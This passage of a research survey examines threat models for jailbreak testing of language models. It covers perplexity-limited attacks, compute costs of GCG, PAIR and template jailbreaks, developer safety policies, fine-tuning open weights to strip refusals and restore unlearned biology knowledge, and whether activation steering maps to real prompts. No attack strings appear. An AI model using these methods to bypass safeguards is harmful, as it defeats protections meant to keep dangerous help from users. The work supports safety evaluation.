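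The phishing sample contains only pages that the detector rated as doubtful, so it would miss any page that someone had optimized well enough to be rated harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues end their talk by admitting that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title. The same view persists in the neighboring field of network intrusion detection, where *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker ever using gradients to evade a detector.

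Attackers face a whole system, not just a model. Facebook's spam detector, for example, has four layers, and the first ones block attacks that rely on volume. The verdict depends on several layers and is delayed, so a spammer gets little feedback to use in improving an attack.

Apruzzese and colleagues also argue that researchers do a poor job of measuring the money and time an attack takes. In a 2021 contest they examined, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on what they knew about phishing, and a criminal in a hurry might well have preferred the third-place method. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at the top four security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave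 any cost in money, and none counted people's time. The group concludes that a defense can be worthwhile even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, since there are more of them.

Most of this evidence concerns spam and phishing before chatbots were widespread. Language models differ in one important way, because one person can use gradients to find an attack string and everyone else can paste it into a chat window. Goodfellow, who partly disagreed with his 2018 co-authors, made the related argument that the number of inputs a model gets wrong matters less than whether attackers can find the errors easily, repeat them and reuse them on other models.

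### Limiting how strange the text may be

"Realistic" is too vague to test against until someone puts numbers on it. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, limit the attacker to text that could plausibly occur in ordinary writing. They measure this with an N-gram model, which is a table of how often short sequences of tokens occur. Theirs uses pairs (bigrams) counted in a trillion tokens of books, web pages, code and Reddit posts. The probability of a token $w_n$ after the token $w_{n-1}$ is

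$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}, w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})}$$

where $C$ is a count. The group adds one to the count of every pair, so that pairs missing from the data still get a small probability. The perplexity of a window of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs, is the geometric mean of the inverse probabilities:

$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

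A prompt counts as a jailbreak only if it works and its perplexity stays below 38,276 in every window of the text. The group chose this limit so that 99.9% of ordinary text passes, which makes it loose. For example, if each of the seven pairs in a window had a probability of one in a thousand, the perplexity would be 1,000. Replacing one of them with a one-in-a-billion pair would raise the perplexity to about 7,200, still well under the limit. Replacing two would raise it to about 51,800, and the prompt would fail.

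In Boreiko and colleagues' tests, the attacker sends a single message and cannot prefill the answer or remove the developer's safety instructions. The attacker may use white-box access while preparing the attack, though only GCG needs it. Boreiko and colleagues also measure the attacker's budget by counting the arithmetic operations (FLOPs) each attack takes.

They ran five attacks on ten models with 300 harmful requests, first without the limit and then in versions adapted to stay within it. The table gives the average success rates.

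| Attack | No limit | Adapted to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PRS (random search for a suffix, inside a fixed template) | 89% | 82% |
| GCG (gradient search for a suffix) | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN (evolves a readable introduction) | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the request) | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST (extends the request with likely words) | 10% | 10% |

The filter stopped practically all unadapted PRS and GCG prompts. The adapted versions lost only a few points, and PRS remained far ahead of the three methods designed to write fluent text. PRS uses no gradients, which fits the critics' view that attackers don't need them. But it is an automated search that produces odd text, so a tester who tried only natural-sounding prompts would have badly underestimated the risk. None of the five attacks involved a skilled person writing prompts by hand.

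A stricter limit stops more attacks but also rejects more honest users. When the group let only 95% of ordinary text pass, PRS had trouble getting above a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7b, compared with 63% under the original limit. The limit also depends on what counts as ordinary text. The text behind the table is mostly English, and when the group translated its requests, the filter rejected 69% of the Finnish versions and 29% of the German ones, compared with 0.3% of the English ones. A realistic attack written in plain Finnish would therefore often fall outside this threat model.

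Earlier filters used a language model to measure how surprising the text was. Boreiko and colleagues preferred a table of token-pair counts for several reasons. It gives the same answer whichever model is under attack, so results are comparable, and it shows exactly which pairs made a prompt suspicious. Looking up a pair takes almost no computing. Because the table isn't a neural network, it also can't be fooled in the ways one can.

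Boreiko and colleagues' main reason is the amount of computation an attack takes. On 50 requests to Llama-2-7b, adapted PRS succeeded 62% of the time against the bigram filter and just as often against a filter that used Llama's own perplexity. The median attack took $5.2 \times 10^{16}$ operations against the bigram filter and $2.3 \times 10^{17}$ against the perplexity filter. At $10^{14}$ operations a second, that is about 9 minutes for the first and 39 for the second. A tester who stopped after 20 minutes might conclude that the second filter was much stronger, even though a slightly more patient attacker would get through just as often. Boreiko and colleagues call this a false sense of security.

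### Counting the attacker's compute

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) see more value in making attacks harder. They borrow the idea of a work factor from cryptography, where people judge a system by the effort it takes to break it. On this view, a model that can be broken is good enough if breaking it takes more effort than the result is worth.

For each attack they plot the share of harmful requests on which it has succeeded against the average compute it has used so far. This risk-compute curve shows how quickly the model gives way, which a single success rate hides. If one model complies at once and another only on the tenth attempt, both have a success rate of 100% after ten attempts. To summarize a curve, the group reads off the compute at which the risk $\hat{R}$ first reaches one half:

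$$C_{0.5} = \min_{\lambda}\,\{\bar{C}(\lambda) : \hat{R}(\lambda) \ge 0.5\}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of attempts allowed, up to ten, and $\bar{C}(\lambda)$ is the average compute used by that point. The table gives some of the results for 200 harmful requests, in trillions of operations. "Templates" is the JailBroken attack, which tries ready-made tricks such as role-play or encoding the request.

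| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | never | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion, after training on example answers | never | never | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion, final version | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |

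The larger Qwen2.5 model takes 20 times as much compute to break with GCG as the smaller one, but less than three times as much with templates. A developer who tested only with GCG would think the larger model was much safer. Most users can't run GCG because they have no access to the model's gradients, but they can copy a template from a website, and they would find the larger model only a little harder to break.

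Which of the two Qwen3 models is safer depends on the attack. The model with extra safety training resists PAIR and the templates a little better, but GCG gets past it on 67% of requests, compared with 36% for the model without that training. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the training's use of adversarial prompts in natural language, which GCG's strings don't resemble. A developer concerned with the worst case would therefore release the model without the extra training, while one concerned with ordinary users would release the model with it.

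To measure how well GCG strings transfer to other models, the group generated strings on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tested them on Qwen3-8B, which it treated as a closed model. The strings worked on 15% of requests, and further optimization did not raise that rate much.

None of these attacks needs enough compute to deter anyone. Running GCG on all 200 requests took between three and ten hours on one graphics processor, or roughly one to three minutes per request. Breaking a good cipher takes more compute than any attacker has, whereas an attack that takes a few seconds is still practical if it takes 20 times as long. The models were small, and GCG ran for ten steps instead of its usual 500. The group also left out adaptive attacks, and FLOPs don't include the hours a person spends devising a new attack, which Apruzzese and colleagues consider an important part of the effort.

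### The attackers that developers name

In their safety policies, AI companies describe the attackers they worry about mostly by skill and resources. The most detailed descriptions are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July. For a model that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, the attackers are individuals and small groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic recommends that a developer show that these attackers would find it difficult to jailbreak the model reliably and keep doing so. It also asks for precautions against opportunistic theft of the weights.

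For a model that could help create new weapons of this kind, Anthropic says it has in mind realistic teams with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs. Safeguards should make it unlikely that such a team could reliably jailbreak the model or cause a catastrophe with stolen or modified weights. For models that can automate AI research, the attackers also include groups backed by the most powerful states and the developer's own employees, up to the chief executive.

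These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to meeting them if its competitors don't. Its own plans include classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it deployed against such requests, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding jailbreaks. It also wants its internal testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the bounty participants combined. This standard is realistic in the critics' sense because it compares the testers with real people trying to break the deployed product.

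Other companies also count people who have the weights as attackers. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines misuse to cover both deployed and "exfiltrated" (stolen) models. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 update, the company has since raised its security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced groups outside government.

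OpenAI's policy sets its "High" threshold for biology at a model that gives novices meaningful help creating known biological threats. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the policy in August 2026. Its Astra model had come close to the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, and the monitoring that OpenAI added uses about 20% more computing. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A policy that classifies attackers by expertise has to change when the model can supply that expertise.

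These descriptions identify the attacker but include few numbers a tester can use, such as how many hours or queries to allow. Any budget they imply is large. A team with millions of dollars could pay for any attack in the two studies above many thousands of times over. Neither a perplexity filter nor a twentyfold increase in compute would hinder that team much, so a tester who wants to test against Anthropic's realistic attacker has to try far stronger attacks than most published evaluations do.

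### When the attacker has the weights

The main reply to the critics is that attackers may gain more access later. If a model served through an API has its weights published or stolen, a realistic attacker then has white-box access. Critics can accept this and test again under an updated threat model, but published weights can't be recalled if the model fails.

OpenAI faced this problem in 2025, before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models. Other developers had mostly checked whether their open models refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that this tests only the released version, which attackers can change. They therefore fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it.

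Although the title refers to the worst case, the threat model is realistic. The imagined attacker understands machine learning, has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing. The attacker can't train a model of this quality from scratch, so they need to download one.

Wallace and colleagues first continued the model's reinforcement learning with a reward for complying with unsafe prompts, which cut refusals to nearly 0% with little effect on its other abilities. They then gave it a web browser and trained it on existing biology question sets and on laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors inserted by another model. The released model had scored zero on one test of free-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After the training, the model did better than human experts on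 that test, but it still did worse than experts at debugging laboratory protocols.

The group compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" threshold. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four internal biology tests and lower on the others. On outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, then one of the strongest open models, which was given a browser. OpenAI concluded that publishing the weights would add little to what attackers could already download, and released gpt-oss. The group had not fine-tuned DeepSeek R1 or the other open models in the same way, so the real lead over them may have been smaller.

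A worst-case test in this study therefore led OpenAI to release a model, contrary to what critics of such tests tend to expect. But the estimate applies only to attackers as of August 2025. The weights stay public while training methods improve and computing gets cheaper, so someone could later elicit more capability from the same model than OpenAI did.

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. OpenAI had cut some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data by about half. To see whether this helped, Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from both gpt-oss and o4-mini, whose training data had not been cut in the same way, and compared them. The two models did about equally well on biology, so the filtering had made no substantial difference.

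Anyone who downloads a model can train it on material that was filtered out of its original training data. Wallace and colleagues think their comparison may mean that extra biology training would bring attackers no quick gains with gpt-oss. If filtering did lower a model's abilities, a realistic test would measure how much of the lost ability such training can restore.

An attacker with the weights has little reason to make only small changes to the activations, since fine-tuning removes refusals permanently and works on every request. A test that searches only small changes therefore gives the tester more power than a chat user has, but less than this attacker has. It can serve as a conservative proxy for attacks on a model behind an API. If the model's weights are public, the tester has to fine-tune it, as OpenAI did.

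## Which internal states a prompt can produce

A search over activations can find a vector that breaks a model, but a chat user can only send text. Whether the failure matters for that user depends partly on whether some text produces the vector. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that activation steering almost always takes a model to states that no prompt can produce. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that a transformer can produce any final state from some input. The results are compatible because the second does not limit the input to text. Neither paper settles whether a prompt can do the same harm as the steering.

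### A model with two tokens

A toy model has only two tokens, "a" and "b", and its internal state is a point in the plane. The state starts at (0, 0). For each token, the model halves the state and then adds (1, 0) for "a" or (0, 1) for "b". The prompt "ba" takes the state to (0, 1) and then to (1, 0.5).

| Prompt | State |
|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) |
| b | (0, 1) |
| aa | (1.5, 0) |
| ab | (0.5, 1) |
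| ba | (1, 0.5) |
| bb | (0, 1.5) |

A map is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. This map is injective because the text can be worked out from the point alone. The two coordinates of an $n$-token prompt add up to $2 - 2^{1-n}$, which determines the length, and the first coordinate then shows which positions held an "a". Without the halving, "ab" and "ba" would both end at (1, 1), so the map would not be injective.

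A map is surjective if every possible output comes from some input. The toy model is far from surjective onto the plane. The coordinates of its states always add up to less than 2, and even below that line prompts reach only separate points. If an attacker steers the model by adding (0.6, 0.5) after every token, the prompt "a" gives (1.6, 0.5). These coordinates add up to 2.1, so no prompt of any length produces that state without steering.

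### Why different prompts give different states

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that real transformers are injective, meaning that no two prompts produce the same vector at the last token, except with special weights that training will never reach.

The proof uses a fact about real-analytic functions, which equal a power series around every point. Polynomials and exponentials are examples, and so are the ordinary parts of a transformer as functions of the weights. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve has no area.

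In the toy model, replace the halving with multiplication by an adjustable weight $r$. Then "ab" gives $(r, 1)$ and "ba" gives $(1, r)$, and the squared distance between them is

$$(r-1)^2 + (1-r)^2 = 2(1-r)^2$$

This is zero only at $r = 1$, and a random draw of $r$ from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being exactly 1. Nikolaou and colleagues apply the same argument to the distance between any two prompts' states, treated as a function of all the weights. They construct by hand one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts, which is enough to rule out the distance being zero everywhere. Developers start training from random weights, which fall outside the set where the distance is zero. Gradient descent then reshapes the distribution of possible weights but doesn't concentrate it on a set with zero volume, so trained weights fall outside that set too.

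The group also looked for collisions among 100,000 real prompts, which make about 5 billion pairs, and found none. They counted two states as a collision if they were less than a millionth apart, and the closest pair in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.129 apart. They then used injectivity to recover prompts from a model's internal states. Their algorithm, SipIt, takes the states at every position in one layer and tries tokens at the first position until one produces the right state. It keeps that token and moves on to the next position. On GPT-2 Small it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error, taking an average of about 28 seconds per prompt.

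### Three theorems about steering

Mishra and colleagues apply the same proof to a steered model, in which someone adds a vector $v$ to the activations at every token position. They compare the steered state of a prompt $s$ at position $i$, written $\tilde h_i(s)$, with the natural state of another prompt $s'$ at position $k$:

$$g = \lVert h_k(s') - \tilde h_i(s) \rVert^2$$

If $g$ is zero, the second prompt reproduces the steered state. Since $g$ is real-analytic, one example where it is above zero shows that it is above zero almost everywhere. The number of prompts is finite, so the exceptions for all of them combined still have zero volume.

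The first theorem covers a steering vector drawn at random. When $v$ is zero, $g$ is the distance between two natural states, and injectivity already implies that this distance is not always zero. Steering with a random vector therefore has probability zero of producing a state that some prompt also produces.

People who steer models usually use the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts, not a random vector, so $v$ depends on the same weights as the states it changes. The second theorem covers this difference-of-means method, provided the two sets aren't too regular. In the toy model, if the first set contains only "ba" and the second only "a", the difference is $(0, r)$, and adding it to the state of "a" gives the state of "ba" for every $r$. Two prompts in each set may not be enough to prevent this, because the sets {ba, bb} and {a, b} give the same vector.

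Mishra and colleagues therefore require at least two prompts per set, some variation in length, and no position at which all the prompts in a set have the same token. Taken literally, the last condition fails for chat models, because their templates put the same markers around every message. This is probably harmless, since markers common to both sets tend to cancel in the subtraction.

In the third theorem, the attacker chooses $v$ so that the steered state matches a natural one. For example, the vector (0, 0.5) moves the toy model's state for "a" exactly onto its state for "ba". But if the next token is "b", the natural state becomes (0.5, 1.25), while the steered state, with the vector added again, becomes (0.5, 1.75). Mishra and colleagues prove that in a transformer, too, the steered and natural states almost surely differ at the next position.

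### The search for matching prompts

Mishra and colleagues used three small chat models, with between half a billion and about one billion parameters, because trying every token takes a lot of compute. They steered the models on ten harmful requests by subtracting the direction associated with refusal, and on ten open questions by adding a vector for an "evil" persona.

SipIt recovered the original prompts from unsteered states, but with steered states it failed at the first token for every model and every prompt. Choosing the nearest token at each position anyway mostly recovered the original prompt, and the model responded to it as it would without steering. For example, the prompt recovered from a request for a program that hacks into a secure network had only a wrong marker at the end, and the model refused it.

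This failure is weaker evidence than it may seem. The first position has no earlier text, so the search there compares the steered state with only one natural state per vocabulary token. SipIt also assumes that the matching prompt has the same length as the original, but many jailbreaks put a long story or a list of examples before the request.

The second experiment allowed longer prompts. Before each harmful request, the group placed up to 64 others, each followed by a steered model's answer. This is a known way to jailbreak a model, and it began to work on Llama-3.2-1B at 32 and 64 examples. The activations were closest to the steered ones with no examples and moved away as examples were added, whereas they should have moved closer if the jailbreak worked the way steering does. On the Qwen and Gemma models, the distance also grew, but only slightly.

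Two features of the experiment limit the conclusions it can support. First, the group counted an answer as a successful attack if it contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. In the sample they print for 64 examples, the model offers "a social media program to promote a secure network", which would not help a hacker. Second, the distance includes every difference between two vectors. Sixty-four examples change much that is unrelated to refusal, so the prompt could be weakening refusal along the same direction as the steering while the total distance grows.

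In a smaller test, the group showed Llama-3.2-1B a steered answer and told it to copy the text. The model copied it word for word, but its activations did not match the steered ones. An attacker learns nothing from such a copy, but quite different internal states can evidently produce the same text.

### When the input can be any vector

Jiang and Haghtalab study the embedding-space attack described earlier, in which the attacker can feed any vectors into the first layer. In the toy model, this attacker can reach any point in the plane with a single token by replacing (1, 0) with that point.

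Whether a real network is surjective in this sense depends on its parts. In the table, "almost always" means for all weights outside a set of measure zero and all outputs outside another such set.

| Component | Surjective for continuous inputs? |
|---|---|
| Two-layer feed-forward network (ReLU or GELU) on its own | Not almost always |
| Standard softmax attention on its own | Not almost always |
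| Retention, a simple kind of linear attention | Almost always |
| Feed-forward network or attention, with normalization before it and a residual connection around it | Always |
| Stack of GPT-style blocks built from these | Almost always |
| Two final states produced one after the other, with the first fed back in | Never |

A feed-forward network on its own can be unable to produce some outputs. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so if all the weights leading to one output are positive, that output can never fall below a fixed value.

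The residual connection removes the problem. A layer of this kind computes $x + f(\text{LN}(x))$, where LN is a normalization step that keeps its result within a fixed size. The term $f(\text{LN}(x))$ therefore never gets longer than some number $M$. To reach a target $y$, the attacker needs an input with

$$x = y - f(\text{LN}(x))$$

The right-hand side always lies within $M$ of $y$, so it maps a large enough ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, any continuous map from a ball to itself has at least one fixed point, and that point is the input the attacker needs. A composition of surjective maps is surjective, so the result also holds for a stack of layers.

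Jiang and Haghtalab tried this on GPT-2 with 20 sentences from 2025 *New York Times* articles, which the model can't have seen in training, and 25 strings of up to 50 random words. Gradient descent found suitable input vectors for all 45, at about ten seconds per token. However, they read the words off all positions in a single pass, whereas a chatbot generates one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next.

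They prove the opposite for that kind of generation (see the last row of the table). The second final state starts from the first, and the stack can move it only a limited distance, so no input produces two successive states farther apart than that limit.

The two papers are compatible because Jiang and Haghtalab let the input vary over a continuous space, while Mishra and colleagues allow only the finite set of points that correspond to text. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that their theorems don't directly apply to prompt attacks, yet they conclude that surjective models can in principle be jailbroken. That conclusion holds for an attacker who controls the embeddings, but it doesn't follow for one who can only enter text.

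Based on these results, an embedding-space attack should in theory be able to produce any internal states at a prompt's positions that steering can, if the attacker can make the input vectors as large as necessary. Text prompts are much more limited than either attack in the states they can produce.

Mishra and colleagues put up to 15 freely adjustable vectors in front of a request and could not get the model to give the steered answer. But in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) used one to five such vectors to make models produce exact passages from books, and even random strings. Their success rate stayed high until the text reached a certain length, roughly proportional to the number of vectors, and then fell sharply. Mishra and colleagues may have failed because the steered answer was too long or their search was too weak,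 so their result is poor evidence that no suitable vectors exist.

### Rounded numbers

These theorems treat activations as real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers round them. The small model from the first section has vectors of 768 numbers. At 16 bits per number, there are $2^{12{,}288}$ possible vectors, or about $10^{3{,}699}$. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{3{,}759}$ prompts of 800 tokens. Since there are more prompts than vectors, some prompts must share their last vector, so the map from prompts to last vectors is not strictly injective. We also can't conclude from counting alone that no prompt produces a particular vector.

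This matters less for steering, which changes the vectors at every position. Each further token adds about 16 bits of choice for the attacker but 12,288 bits of model state, so a whole sequence of steered vectors is still very unlikely to match any prompt.

Rounding has caused few collisions in practice. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found no collisions in Llama and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, and a modest number at 4 bits. Mishra and colleagues repeated their experiments on a Llama model compressed to 4 bits and got similar results, although their theory does not cover this case.

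### Nearby states and other routes to the same behavior

It is easy to prove that no prompt produces a given state exactly, because prompts can produce only finitely many states, and these occupy no volume in a continuous space. Adding a random vector a billionth of a unit long to the natural state of any harmless prompt almost surely gives a state that no prompt produces, yet the model will behave as before. The theorems of Mishra and colleagues apply to this tiny change just as they do to a vector that switches off refusal, and they also apply to a model that never refuses anything.

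Suppose the toy model has stored the ending of the detective novel. One version outputs the ending whenever its two coordinates add up to more than 1.2, and another only when they add up to more than 2. Steering "a" to (1.6, 0.5) makes both versions output the ending, though no prompt produces that state in either version. However, every two-token prompt makes the first version output the ending, and no prompt makes the second version do so.

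A tester can therefore ask about reachability in three ways. Here $h(s)$ is the state after prompt $s$, $h^*$ is the steered state, and $L(s)$ is the loss, which is 1 if the model misbehaves.

| Kind of reachability | Condition for some prompt $s$ |
|---|---|
| Exact | $h(s) = h^*$ |
| Approximate | $\lVert h(s) - h^* \rVert \le \epsilon$ |
| Behavioral | $L(s) = 1$ |

Mishra and colleagues answer the first question and leave the second for future work. Someone worried about misuse mainly needs an answer to the third. In one caption, they claim that no real prompt exhibits the steered behavior, which is stronger than what their theorems prove. They are more careful in the text, where they grant that jailbreaks may succeed in ways that don't resemble steering. Their main conclusion is correct that success with steering does not by itself imply a weakness to prompts, but the second version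 of the toy model is enough to establish it.

How small $\epsilon$ must be depends on how quickly behavior changes as the internal state changes. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes experiments that gradually moved activations just after the first layer from one prompt's state to another's. The output hardly changed for most of the way and then changed abruptly, usually at a single boundary. These boundaries became sharper with training and in larger models. If a harmful steered state lies in the same stable region, where output hardly changes, as some prompt's state, that prompt will probably have much the same effect. If the region contains no prompt's state, an attacker who can only write prompts may be unable to cause the harm, unless they can do so in another way.

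Different internal states often lead to the same words, so there can be many routes to the same answer. Meyer and colleagues divide the space of final states into regions according to the most likely next token. Every state in the region for "jumps" gives that word, whether or not it came from "The quick brown fox". The regions for a sequence of tokens shrink exponentially as the sequence gets longer, so a prompt has to match a steered state very closely to reproduce a whole answer word for word. An attacker rarely needs the exact wording, because any answer with the harmful information is enough.

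Testers could also make their internal attacks more like prompts. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured what an instruction does to a model's activations by running the same answer with and without the instruction and subtracting. When the instruction was to be sycophantic, it changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. They therefore trained a version whose strength varies from token to token:

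$$\tilde h_i = h_i + \alpha\, \lambda(h_i)\, z$$

Here $z$ is the steering direction, $\alpha$ sets the overall strength, and $\lambda$ is a small function that adjusts the strength at each token based on the current activations. This worked better than existing steering methods and compared favorably with prompting on two of the three benchmarks. Heyman and Vandeputte wanted better control over a model's behavior, but a tester could use the same method to look for failures in states closer to those that prompts produce, though no prompt could produce those states exactly.

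### A hardened model under two attacks

Mishra and colleagues also compared steering with a much simpler attack, which forces the model to begin its answer with the word "Here". They call this a black-box attack, but it requires prefilling, which many chat services don't allow. They ran both attacks on 572 harmful requests and again counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success.

| Model | No attack | Answer starts with "Here" | Steering |
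|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 55.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 49.8% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3-8B with LAT | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

The last row is the paper's clearest evidence that a model can have one kind of robustness without the other. LAT, which trains a model against limited changes to its activations, stopped the forced opening completely but did little against steering. A tester who used steering as a substitute for prompt attacks would have rated this model nearly as weak as the original Llama-3-8B, even though the two models are 93 percentage points apart on the "Here" attack.

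In the other six rows, a model that was vulnerable to steering was also vulnerable to a single forced word. The theorems apply equally to all seven models, so they can't explain why one is different. The 0% also comes from only one very simple attack. The Llama 3 models that Sheshadri and colleagues hardened were still vulnerable to some prefilled answers and reworded requests.

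## How well attacks on internals predict attacks by prompt

Mishra and colleagues could break a LAT-trained model by steering its activations, but not by forcing the first word of its answer. Testers can run both internal and prompt attacks on many models to measure how often one succeeds where the other fails. They don't need a theory of which internal states prompts can reach.

### Ranking, estimating and bounding

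Let $p(m)$ be the success rate of the best prompt attack on model $m$, and $q(m)$ the success rate of some other attack that a tester would like to use as a proxy for it. The proxy could be useful in three ways:

- It ranks models if $q(m_1) < q(m_2)$ whenever $p(m_1) < p(m_2)$.
- It estimates the success rate if $q(m)$ is close to $p(m)$.
- It bounds the success rate from above if $p(m) \le q(m)$ for every model.

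A proxy can do any one of these and fail at the other two, as these invented figures show.

| Model | Best prompt attack | Proxy that only ranks | Proxy that only estimates | Proxy that only bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1% | 13% | 90% |
| B | 14% | 2% | 11% | 80% |
| C | 50% | 3% | 53% | 85% |
| D | 54% | 4% | 51% | 70% |

A developer choosing between two versions of a model only needs a proxy that ranks them correctly. Someone estimating the risk needs a proxy that predicts how often prompt attacks succeed. The argument for a conservative proxy requires one that never underestimates that rate, though such a bound can be uninformative, since a proxy that gave 100% for every model would meet the requirement.

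Researchers usually report correlations. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Kendall's looks at every pair of models and asks whether the proxy puts the two in the right order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Spearman's coefficient also measures agreement in order. The estimating proxy has a Pearson correlation of 0.99 with the prompt attacks, but its $\tau$ is only 0.33 because it reverses the order of A and B, and of C and D. None of these coefficients can show that a proxy is a bound. Halving all of a proxy's scores would leave the correlations unchanged, but the bound might fail.

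### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Che and colleagues made the most direct comparison of internal and prompt attacks. They used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B and saved eight versions from each method during training, which gave them 65 models including the original. They measured each attack by how many points it added to a model's score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology.

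Four of the five prompt attacks were automated searches (GCG, AutoPrompt, BEAST and a version of PAIR). The fifth was a handwritten opening that presented the questions as part of an expert-checked answer key. The embedding and latent attacks adjusted the vectors of the line that introduces the test, at the embedding layer or at layer 5, and could move them only a limited distance.

The other four attacks changed the weights. Pruning removed the 15% of weights that seemed to matter least. "Benign" fine-tuning trained the model on Wikipedia text, which has no special connection to hazardous biology. The two adversarial fine-tuning attacks trained it on biology texts, one by updating all the weights and the other with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

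The internal attacks also needed less compute. GCG needed between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes, while the embedding and latent attacks needed 600 forward and 600 backward passes each. Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning needed 16 or fewer of each.

Some of the unlearned models could barely write fluent English, and a model that has forgotten everything is not a useful test case. Che and colleagues therefore gave each model $M'$ a weight based on how selectively it had forgotten, compared with the original $M$:

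$$S = \frac{[\text{bio}(M) - \text{bio}(M')] - [\text{general}(M) - \text{general}(M')]}{\text{bio}(M) - \text{bio}(\text{guessing})}$$

A score of 1 means that the model has dropped to guessing on biology and lost nothing else. The original model scores 0.

The table gives test scores for the original and for the best version from each unlearning method.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
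|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |

Tampering did better than prompts against every unlearning method, usually by a wide margin. The better of the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The exception appears to be the original model, which had no removed knowledge for fine-tuning to restore.

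The same table shows that this bound is of little use for ranking the models. Of the eight methods, gradient difference was the best at resisting prompts but the second worst at resisting tampering, ahead of only ELM. Excluding the original model, the rank correlation between the last two columns is slightly negative.

### The attacks that correlate and the attack that bounds

The success rates of embedding attacks, latent attacks, pruning and benign fine-tuning all correlated with those of prompt attacks, but adversarial fine-tuning gave the upper bound on prompt attacks' success. The figures below are second-hand, from OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the study. The last column shows how often each attack did better than the prompt attacks.

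| Tampering attack | Pearson correlation with prompt attacks | Did better than prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 0.87 | 20% |
| Benign fine-tuning | 0.84 | 51% |
| Latent perturbation | 0.66 | 72% |
| Embedding attack | 0.58 | 54% |
| Better of two adversarial fine-tuning attacks | −0.16 | 98% |

The 98% figure is consistent with 64 of 65 models. If the other figures are also right, pruning predicted attacks by prompt best but gave the worst bound on them, and adversarial fine-tuning gave the best bound but had no predictive value.

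This only partly supports using activation perturbations as a conservative proxy for prompt attacks. The latent attack failed to beat prompts in more than a quarter of comparisons, so it is not an upper bound. It probably fell short because it was limited in where and how far it could move the activations. A tester who wants an upper bound should fine-tune the model.

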